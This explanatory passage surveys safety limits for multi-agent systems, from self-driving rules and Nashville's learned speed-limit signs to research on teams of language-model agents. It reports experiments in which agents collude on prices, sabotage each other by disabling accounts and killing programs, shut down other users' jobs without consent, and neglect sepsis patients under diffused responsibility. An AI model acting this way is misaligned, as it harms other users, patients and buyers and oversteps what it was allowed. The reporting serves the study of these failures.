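Cars are often in the robot's position. A car with traffic on every side can't prevent another from swerving into it. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua concluded that it is impossible to guarantee that a self-driving car will never be in an accident, but possible to guarantee that it will never cause one. Under their rules, which they called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a car must not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or take its right of way when another driver doesn't yield. It must also be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another.

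They turn these rules into formulas. The minimum distance to the car in front is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or zero if that is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car and w that of the front car. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, may accelerate at up to a in the meantime, and then brakes at b or harder. B is the hardest the front car might brake. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with a response time of 1 second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8, the distance is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

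One argument for the rules is that road testing can't establish safety, since it would require enormous distances and have to be repeated after every software update. The rules stay the same when the software changes. Another argument is by induction. A car that starts at a safe distance, and brakes as required whenever the distance becomes unsafe, never hits the car in front. If every road user followed all the rules, there would be no collisions. The car can also check its neighbours one by one, without predicting what everyone on the road will do together. Engineers can then let a learned policy decide when to overtake or merge, provided each manoeuvre obeys the rules.

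The required distance depends heavily on the values engineers choose. If b is 6 instead of 4, it falls from 56.5 to about 36 metres. A low value of b makes the car safer behind a sudden stop, but the long gap invites other drivers to cut in. A high value may overstate how hard the car can brake on a wet road. Passengers can also be hurt in a crash that their car is not to blame for, and they probably care more about avoiding injury than blame. The rule about avoiding crashes reduces this risk but does not remove it.

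### Agents that go on learning

Shields and barrier functions can stay in place while agents learn. But a road authority, say, may have no way to install a shield in other people's software, and may still want to know where their learning could lead. Czechowski and Oliehoek, in *Safe Multi-agent Learning via Trapping Regions*, propose checking this in advance. They write learning as

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ηF(xₜ),

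where x lists the settings of all the agents' policies, F is the direction in which they learn and η is the step size. A trapping region is a set of settings that learning can't leave. If the steps are small enough, it suffices to check the boundary. Wherever a setting is at its lower limit, the next update must raise it, and wherever it is at its upper limit, the next update must lower it.

This doesn't require the agents to converge. In one of Czechowski and Oliehoek's examples, two learners, much like the players in matching pennies, never settle unless they start exactly at the equilibrium, but they provably stay inside a small square around it.

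Their practical example has four sets of traffic lights in a simulator. Each set has a 60-second cycle and learns how many seconds of green to give one direction, with the rest going to the other. Both directions should get at least 20 seconds, so all four settings must stay between 20 and 40. Each setting has two limits, so the region of allowed settings has eight faces, and the researchers tested 125 points on each. At all 1,000 points, learning pushed the settings back inside the region. The check took half an hour on 32 processors, whereas simulating one run of 500 learning steps took eight hours.

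A sample of points is a proof only if the researchers also know how sharply the direction of learning can change between the points, which they didn't for the simulator. The number of points needed also grows exponentially with the number of sets of lights. With five values per setting, ten sets would need about 39 million points. And an engineer with access to the lights could enforce this particular limit directly by keeping them within the range of 20 to 40 seconds. The method makes more sense for an authority that wants to approve other people's learning systems before they go on the road, a use Czechowski and Oliehoek suggest.

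### The speed limits near Nashville

The best-documented field case is also about traffic. Since 8 March 2024, learned policies have set the speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who assessed the system's first six months, describe 67 overhead signs, each controlled by its own agent. Every 30 seconds, each agent chooses a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles per hour, based on the speed and density of nearby traffic and the limit chosen for the next sign down the road.

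The team trained eight agents with MAPPO on a simulated seven-mile stretch, using one shared policy. The rewards encouraged low limits in congestion, high limits on a clear road, and a gradual slowdown for drivers approaching a queue. The team then froze the policy and put four rules around it:

- The limit may drop by at most 10 miles per hour from one sign to the next as drivers approach slower traffic. The program removes actions that would break this rule before the agent chooses.
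- A limit mustn't be far from the actual speed of traffic. If the policy picks 30, or picks 70 on a crowded road, the program moves the limit towards the measured speed.
- No limit may exceed the legal maximum for that stretch.
- A single sign may not show a higher limit than the signs on both sides of it. If three signs in a row would show 30, 60 and 50, the program changes the 60 to 50.

The team first ran the system on live data without letting it control the signs. Zhang and colleagues report that after launch, the policy made up to 98% of decisions without an override. That figure excludes signs with a lower legal maximum, which the shared policy was never trained on. Including them, the share was 81% towards Nashville and 87% in the other direction. The 98% figure also covers the whole day, most of which is easy. During the eastbound rush hour, the rules overrode 13.5% of decisions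 even with those signs excluded. The 98% also includes choices that the 10-mile rule had already restricted.

The clearest gain was in warning drivers. On 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, cameras on a four-mile section recorded how often a sign showed 30 before traffic fell below that speed. The learned system gave this warning in 88.6% of cases, while the older rule-based program, which ran alongside without controlling the signs, would have given it in 74.4%. False warnings were rare for both. When the researchers scored the learned system with the same roadside radar it used for its decisions, it seemed to be right 98% of the time, so that test alone would have hidden most of its misses.

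The effect on crashes is much less certain. The table includes figures from the state's transport department, TDOT, which compared March to December 2024 with the same months of 2021 and 2022.

| Measure | Before | After | What set the limits afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes a month, limits lowered (Zhang and colleagues) | 18.4 | 15.8 | older rules, then the learned policy |
| Crashes a month, limits at maximum (Zhang and colleagues) | 23.6 | 26.5 | older rules, then the learned policy |
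| All crashes, March to December (TDOT) | 1,528 | 1,283 | the learned policy |
| Serious-injury crashes, March to December (TDOT) | 27 | 30 | the learned policy |

The first two rows compare the year before the signs went live in June 2023 with the year after, and the learned policy controlled the signs for only the last few months. Together, the rows total about 42 crashes a month in both years, while traffic grew by 6.6%. US DOT's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) credits the system with a 14% reduction in crashes, but that figure covers only crashes while speed limits were lowered and combines results from both controllers.

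TDOT used only the learned policy in the later period. Crashes fell by 16%, compared with 1% in the earlier rule-based phase. But they had also fallen by 18% in the summer of 2023, before either phase began, so something else was clearly affecting the numbers. The rise in serious-injury crashes from 27 to 30 could easily be chance. The department didn't switch the system off for a comparison because it didn't want to deprive drivers of the possible benefits.

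Other evaluations add to the uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues found that secondary crashes, which follow from an earlier one, fell by half. *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies* (Gu and Han, 2025) reports a fall of 13.8% for the speed limits and lane signs together. It also reports that drivers in the fast lane often ignored the limits, and that rush-hour congestion started 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasted 30 to 60 minutes longer than before. Variable limits can help without learning. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a Belgian study that found 18% fewer injury crashes after variable limits were introduced.

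CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24* reports 70 million decisions in the first year. A sign's decisions 30 seconds apart are usually almost the same, so these are far from 70 million independent trials, and their number doesn't establish whether the limits secure safety.

Nashville is an example of how engineers can use a learned policy without any theorem about MAPPO. They can ensure that the signs obey the four rules by checking each speed limit before posting it. This doesn't ensure fewer crashes, because those depend on what drivers do.

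### Where limits run out

A limit is only as reliable as the model it is based on. The corridor robots keep their distance if their sensors and brakes work as assumed, and the driving rules can't protect a pedestrian the car hasn't detected. Engineers can reduce this risk by testing brakes and sensors separately, which is far easier than testing every situation a team of agents might meet. Other agents that learn are harder to model, because they may discover that a shielded car always gives way and start forcing it to.

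Limits can also conflict. The two robots in the corridor will slow down and stop about a metre apart, and if each needs to get past, they'll stay there even though the barrier function is working as designed. Someone has to add a rule for which robot backs up and check that it doesn't break the first one. The Nashville program, as its designers describe it, applies the legal maximum after the 10-mile rule. If operators set a temporary maximum of 50 at roadworks, the 10-mile rule could already have left the sign before it at 70, a drop of 20. The traffic centre's software checks the limits again before posting them, which is a sensible precaution when rules are applied in sequence.

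The more serious difficulty is that engineers must be able to specify the harm precisely. This is easy for distance and speed but hard for collusion between pricing programs, because a price of 5 may result from a silent agreement or from higher costs, and a shield that checks only the price can't distinguish the two. A regulator could impose a maximum price instead, but would need to know the sellers' costs and keep the cap up to date. Nobody has a formula for whether an assistant has treated a stranger fairly or misled someone without telling a lie.

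Even a harm that is easy to count may be caused by many agents together rather than by any one of them. If a rule let each of the restaurant assistants described earlier hold at most three tables, a thousand assistants could all obey it and still hold 3,000 tables while using only 1,000. Preventing this requires a limit on the total, and someone who can see all the bookings and has the authority to refuse one.

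## Whether capable language-model agents coordinate without further help

People already run large groups of software agents like the imaginary restaurant assistants. A language-model agent uses a large language model to read its task in ordinary language and to act by writing messages, running code and using other programs. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) mentions a mathematical result that OpenAI obtained with roughly 10,000 agents working at once. Developers mostly train the underlying model to work alone and only later put copies of it into a team. According to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, they often handle coordination by hard-coding a role for each copy. These teams are therefore a good test of a premise central to Dafoe and colleagues' case, that being good at solitary tasks doesn't make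 an agent good at cooperating.

### Where the theorems don't fit

The theorems described earlier concern games in which each agent has a fixed set of actions, receives a numerical reward and usually plays long enough to learn. Language-model agents fit this description badly.

There is no useful way to list the actions of an agent that can write text and run programs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are 10⁵⁰ possible messages of ten tokens. The options can also change during the task, because one agent may write a new tool for the others or lock them out of a computer.

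The rewards are often unknown too. A user may ask an agent to catch nearly all cases of a disease and keep costs low, without stating how many dollars it is worth to avoid a missed case. An experimenter can score the result afterwards, but a Nash equilibrium is defined by comparing the returns from different policies, and nobody has specified those returns here.

Language-model agents also often lack the repeated play that tit-for-tat and reputation rely on. The underlying model usually doesn't change while the agents work, so a theorem about where learning converges doesn't apply then. It could apply during training, if developers trained the team together.

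### Copies of one model

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with groups of the company's Claude models. In one, 45 copies of Claude Mythos Preview looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects and shared what they learned on a forum. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned a part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million. The group found about three times as many flaws per token, but roughly half of its flaws were outside the directories where the independent agents had to search. Within those directories, both methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw, so the group gained mainly from being free to choose where to look.

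When agents look for flaws, one that misses a flaw doesn't spoil the others' search, but building software together is harder because the parts have to fit. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build an online fantasy game, and all the games were bad. In the 80-agent runs, two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but merged few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely by having each agent keep to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged most of their changes. Assigning roles, or making one agent the chief executive, made little difference.

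Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice at the same moment, as the two robots at the door did. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branches the same name. In another test, agents that could not communicate flooded a shared queue with requests, and in one run the queue accepted 117 of 2.4 million jobs.

Similar agents can also easily agree at other people's expense. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a market where they all had the same wholesale cost and each tried to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they started colluding almost immediately, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. One wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". Without the channel, they used the public listings to match each other's prices to the penny. That is weaker evidence of collusion, since sellers who compete their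 prices down to cost also end up with equal prices. Slow learning was a main reason to doubt that the Q-learning sellers described earlier posed a practical danger, but these agents needed no practice to collude.

Anthropic also tested whether groups can pool what their members know. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, and only one agent knew each decisive fact. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the other models did so 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the difficulty was in sharing the facts and acting on them.

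Making agents more trusting would also make them easier to mislead. With one liar among four informants, Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to 62% at the highest rates of lying, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

In the most alarming experiment, three copies of the same model received conflicting instructions. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and at first none knew about the others. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down each other's programs. Over 120 episodes per model, Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98%, while most runs of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The experiment shows that following one's own user's instructions isn't enough to prevent such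 fights, but not how often they happen, because the researchers had made the conflict unavoidable and given the agents a lot of power over a shared computer.

### Separate agents for separate users

Most shared resources cause milder conflicts. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a coordinator, which is one agent that serves every user, with a team in which each user has a separate agent and the agents can exchange messages. They built 77 scenarios in four environments:

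- Researchers' agents share a computing budget that is too small for all their jobs.
- Programmers' agents try to get bug fixes into a release before a deadline.
- Patients' agents need urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, which means moving someone else's routine appointment.
- Personal assistants arrange a group order or booking, and one user has a special request.

The table gives average results for two Claude models in the first three environments, as a percentage of the best possible.

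| | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Software release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the fourth environment, coordinators honoured the special request about twice as often as teams. OpenAI's GPT models also did worse as teams there.

The causes varied. In the budget scenarios, many agents never did anything. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. In the group bookings, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the special request, but had it in view when ordering only 47–67% of the time, because the message was often still unread.

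More communication didn't always help. At the clinic, where the agents could already read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81% of the time without messages and 70% with them.

A group can also score high while its agents treat individuals badly. In the budget scenarios, GPT and Qwen agents shut down or shrank other users' jobs without consent several times per episode, while Opus 5 agents never did. The episodes in which agents did this usually scored higher than the rest.

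Paliskara and colleagues found remedies, but each worked only in certain environments. For the computing budget, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator once they had a lead agent told to rank jobs by value. For the group bookings, the researchers reran failed Opus 5 episodes. Allowing only a lead agent to check out kept the special request in 47% of them, against 46% for a plain rerun. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the figure to 73%.

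At the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. But the coordinator hadn't received those instructions, so the comparison doesn't show that teams are better. The teams' improvement suggests that much of their earlier shortfall came from agents offering patients a later date or another alternative when they should have moved a routine appointment.

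### When safety is nobody's task

Agents that all work for one owner can have problems too. Shen and colleagues found that AI teams were more effective but less aligned than single agents. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*.

In their main task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend at most $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500)/100 = $1,445 per patient. The agents couldn't meet both goals and had to decide which mattered more.

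A single agent tended to put patients first, while a team of one manager and eight programmers did so less often. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for two other models. The teams' programs cost less, so the difference came more from how the teams weighed patients against cost than from a lack of skill.

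Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Each programmer had one module to write. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but 4 points higher after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours.

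This evidence is good but not conclusive. Another language model judged the behaviours from the transcripts, and it had access to the outcome of each run, which could have biased its judgements. It had to support each one with a quotation, which limits that risk. The explanation also worked less well on a second task, in which a news recommender had to balance page views against misinformation. The three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap on that task for only one model.

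Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system didn't reliably help either. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. The two measures seem to work differently. The lead restored testing and repair, while the written requirements made agents more cautious without changing how often they tested. Even with both measures, Opus 4.6 was still about 8 points short on the news task.

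No single programmer is clearly at fault for this behaviour. Developers train agents to stay within their assigned task, and an agent that rewrote its colleagues' files whenever it disagreed would be dangerous in other ways.

Earlier teams often failed at the task itself. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 200 records of work by seven systems and sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. Depending on the system, 41% to 87% of tasks failed. Those systems used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, so the rates are out of date, but some of the same mistakes persist. In failed runs examined in *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), agents often moved without confirming a puzzle's layout with their partner, or passed on incomplete information.

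### Teams that outperform independent agents

Despite these failures, there is strong evidence that communication can help. Park and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. They compared teams of communicating agents with the best of several independent agents. A team of three solved 4.6% of games, about as many as the best of 13 independent agents, and a team of five solved 8.0%, about as many as the best of 33.

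The gains came from only a few games. In one game, 64 agents working alone never succeeded, while teams of five won 65% of the time. Newer models succeed easily on this benchmark, so the result is evidence about communication rather than the limits of AI.

Park and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model. Suppose a task has several steps, and Xᵢⱼ is the time that agent i needs for step j. Then

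time for the fastest independent agent = minᵢ Σⱼ Xᵢⱼ,

time for the team = Σⱼ minᵢ Xᵢⱼ.

If agent 1 needs 1 hour for the first step and 9 for the second, and agent 2 needs 9 hours for the first and 1 for the second, each takes 10 hours alone. Together they need 2, because each can continue from a step the other has completed.

This works only if the agents can tell when a step has succeeded, pass it on, and then keep trying different things, since five agents that all copy the same idea are no better than one. ARC-AGI-3 tells agents when they finish a level. Feedback along the way is less reliable on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, where teams of two solved 60.7% and the better of two independent agents solved 62.4%. That comparison used only a few trials, but it is consistent with the explanation.

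Several small teams of agents can outperform one large team. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 100 agents the same task for 12 hours and kept the best result. Ten separate teams of ten beat 100 independent agents on 10 of 12 tasks. They also beat a single team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where the researchers tested one.

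If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N attempts averages μ + σa, where a is about 1.54 for ten attempts and 2.51 for 100. On one machine-learning task, single agents had a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 would average about 82. Teams of ten had a mean of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams would average about 92. Communication raised the mean enough to outweigh the smaller number of attempts. A single team of 100 makes only one attempt, so it can't benefit from picking the best of several scores.

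The benefit also varies between similar tasks. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), a communicating team was 13% ahead of independent agents on one programming problem and slightly behind on another.

### What separates the gains from the losses

Teams did best when all the agents had the same goal, a program could score each attempt, and only the best result counted. Under those conditions, an unproductive agent did the team little harm. Teams did worst when the agents had to divide something scarce, when one agent's mistake damaged another's work, or when success was a matter of judgement that no program could check along the way. No single experiment varied all these features, so their relative importance is uncertain.

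A manager helps in some studies and hurts in others, perhaps because the tasks differ. Wang and colleagues found that teams did worse when one agent assigned the work. In a search for the best solution, a manager may stop the other agents from following their own promising ideas. When agents share a computing budget, someone has to decide whose jobs run first, and a lead agent did that.

Results also depend on how many moves the agents are allowed. When Park and colleagues divided one agent's normal allowance of moves among five agents, the team did worse than the single agent. Reading and writing messages takes effort before it brings any benefit.

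A team should also be compared with other ways of spending the same money. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams on building 50 web applications, at two settings for how much the model reasons. Scores are the percentage of tests passed, and costs are per application.

| | Score, single | Score, team | Cost, single | Cost, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium effort | 77.6 | 84.9 | $1.22 | $3.07 |
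| GPT 6 Sol, maximum effort | 89.0 | 90.4 | $4.82 | $8.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | 91.5 | 91.2 | $4.08 | $9.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 89.8 | 93.2 | $23.77 | $122 |

Only the first gain was statistically significant. A Sol user could get a higher score by asking a single agent to think harder, but this cost more than the medium-effort team and took three times as long. For Opus at maximum effort, the team cost five times as much for a gain that may be due to chance. Each set-up ran only once, and other kinds of work may give different results.

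### Training a team together

If agents coordinate badly because they learned to work alone, one answer is to train them as a team. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, adapted group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way to train a single language model, which needs no critic to estimate returns. Their method works as follows:

1. The team attempts the same task several times. Each attempt gets one reward R, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
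2. For each agent k, the program takes the steps at which that agent acted, and computes the mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ of the rewards those steps led to.
3. Each of the agent's outputs gets the advantage (R − μₖ)/σₖ.
4. The program updates the agent's model with PPO's clipped objective, using these advantages.

Ordinary GRPO differs in the second step, where it uses one mean μ and one standard deviation σ for the whole team. This can skew training when some agents act mostly in unusual attempts. Suppose nine attempts out of ten succeed, so μ is 0.9 and σ is 0.3. A search agent acts once in the failed attempt and once in a successful one. Its advantages are −3 and about +0.33, so the failure dominates its training. Using the agent's own mean and standard deviation, both 0.5, gives advantages of −1 and +1.

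Feng and colleagues prove that the shared baseline multiplies the main part of an agent's average squared gradient by

(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²)/σ².

In the example, the factor is (0.25 + 0.16)/0.09, or about 4.6. With separate baselines, it is always 1. In experiments, ordinary GRPO produced spikes in gradient size, and the new method largely removed them. Average scores rose by 5.6% on mathematics with two agents and by 15.2% on information search with three. *SRPO* (2026) reports that a different way of averaging the training signal also made gradients steadier, though the comparison used only one run of each kind.

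With separate baselines, an agent learns nothing from its attempts if they all failed, because its rewards are all the same. The proof also concerns only the size of the gradients, not whether the team improves. Agents that update from the same batch of experience can still undo each other's progress.

Other researchers have applied the theory of sequential agent updates to language models. *SeeUPO* (2026) uses heterogeneous-agent mirror learning to obtain convergence guarantees for agents that act over several turns. *SAT* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) updates language models one at a time and limits each agent's KL divergence to δ in every state. A team of three 4-billion-parameter models trained this way beat a 32-billion-parameter model by 3.9% on average in a mathematics competition.

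Their theorem is less useful than it looks. Even with perfect estimates, the improvement it guarantees from one agent's turn is

L − 2γ/(1 − γ)² · M · √(δ/2),

where L is the expected gain in the states the team already visits and M is the largest possible advantage. But an agent that changes only a little can't gain much, and L is at most 2M√(δ/2)/(1 − γ). The penalty is therefore at least γ/(1 − γ) times the gain. For any γ of one half or more, the formula never guarantees an improvement, however small the step. With γ at 0.99, the penalty is at least 99 times the gain. The bound behind HATRPO avoids this because its penalty is proportional to the KL divergence itself, so it shrinks faster than the gain as steps get smaller. The case for training teams this way thus depends on the test scores, as it did for MAPPO.

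Both *SAT* and *Dr. MAS* train agents that share one reward, so their results don't show that joint training would help agents that serve different users with conflicting interests.

### Do stronger models close the gap?

Cemri and colleagues conjectured in 2025 that better models alone wouldn't fix the failures they found. Anthropic likewise concludes that coordination "doesn't naturally emerge" from greater intelligence or from aligning each agent individually. Some of Anthropic's own results don't fit this conclusion well. Without special help, Mythos 5 pooled facts far better than earlier models and nearly always reached a truce. However, the models differ in how Anthropic trained them as well as in ability, so either could explain the improvement.

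On some other tests, stronger models had larger gaps. In the sepsis task, Mythos Preview was the most capable of the five models, and its team fell furthest below the single agent. In the computing-budget scenarios, the Opus 5 team scored more than twice as much as the Sonnet 5 team, but the coordinator improved too, and the gap between coordinator and team grew from 20 points to 34. On the news task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models lost 12 to 17.

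Stronger models may also gain less from working in a team. When Wang and colleagues repeated their tests with a stronger model, teams added little on tasks that a single agent already did well. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) draw the same conclusion in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. This finding is a reason to use fewer agents for such tasks, but it doesn't help when the agents belong to different people and have to deal with each other.

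For now, an operator can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of the single model, or from the same team's results on a different task. The only direct check is to run the whole team on the work it will do and compare its results with those of one agent. This takes a lot of compute. A team of Opus 5 agents uses about 3.4 billion tokens in a single pass through the 74 scenarios that Paliskara and colleagues plan to release.
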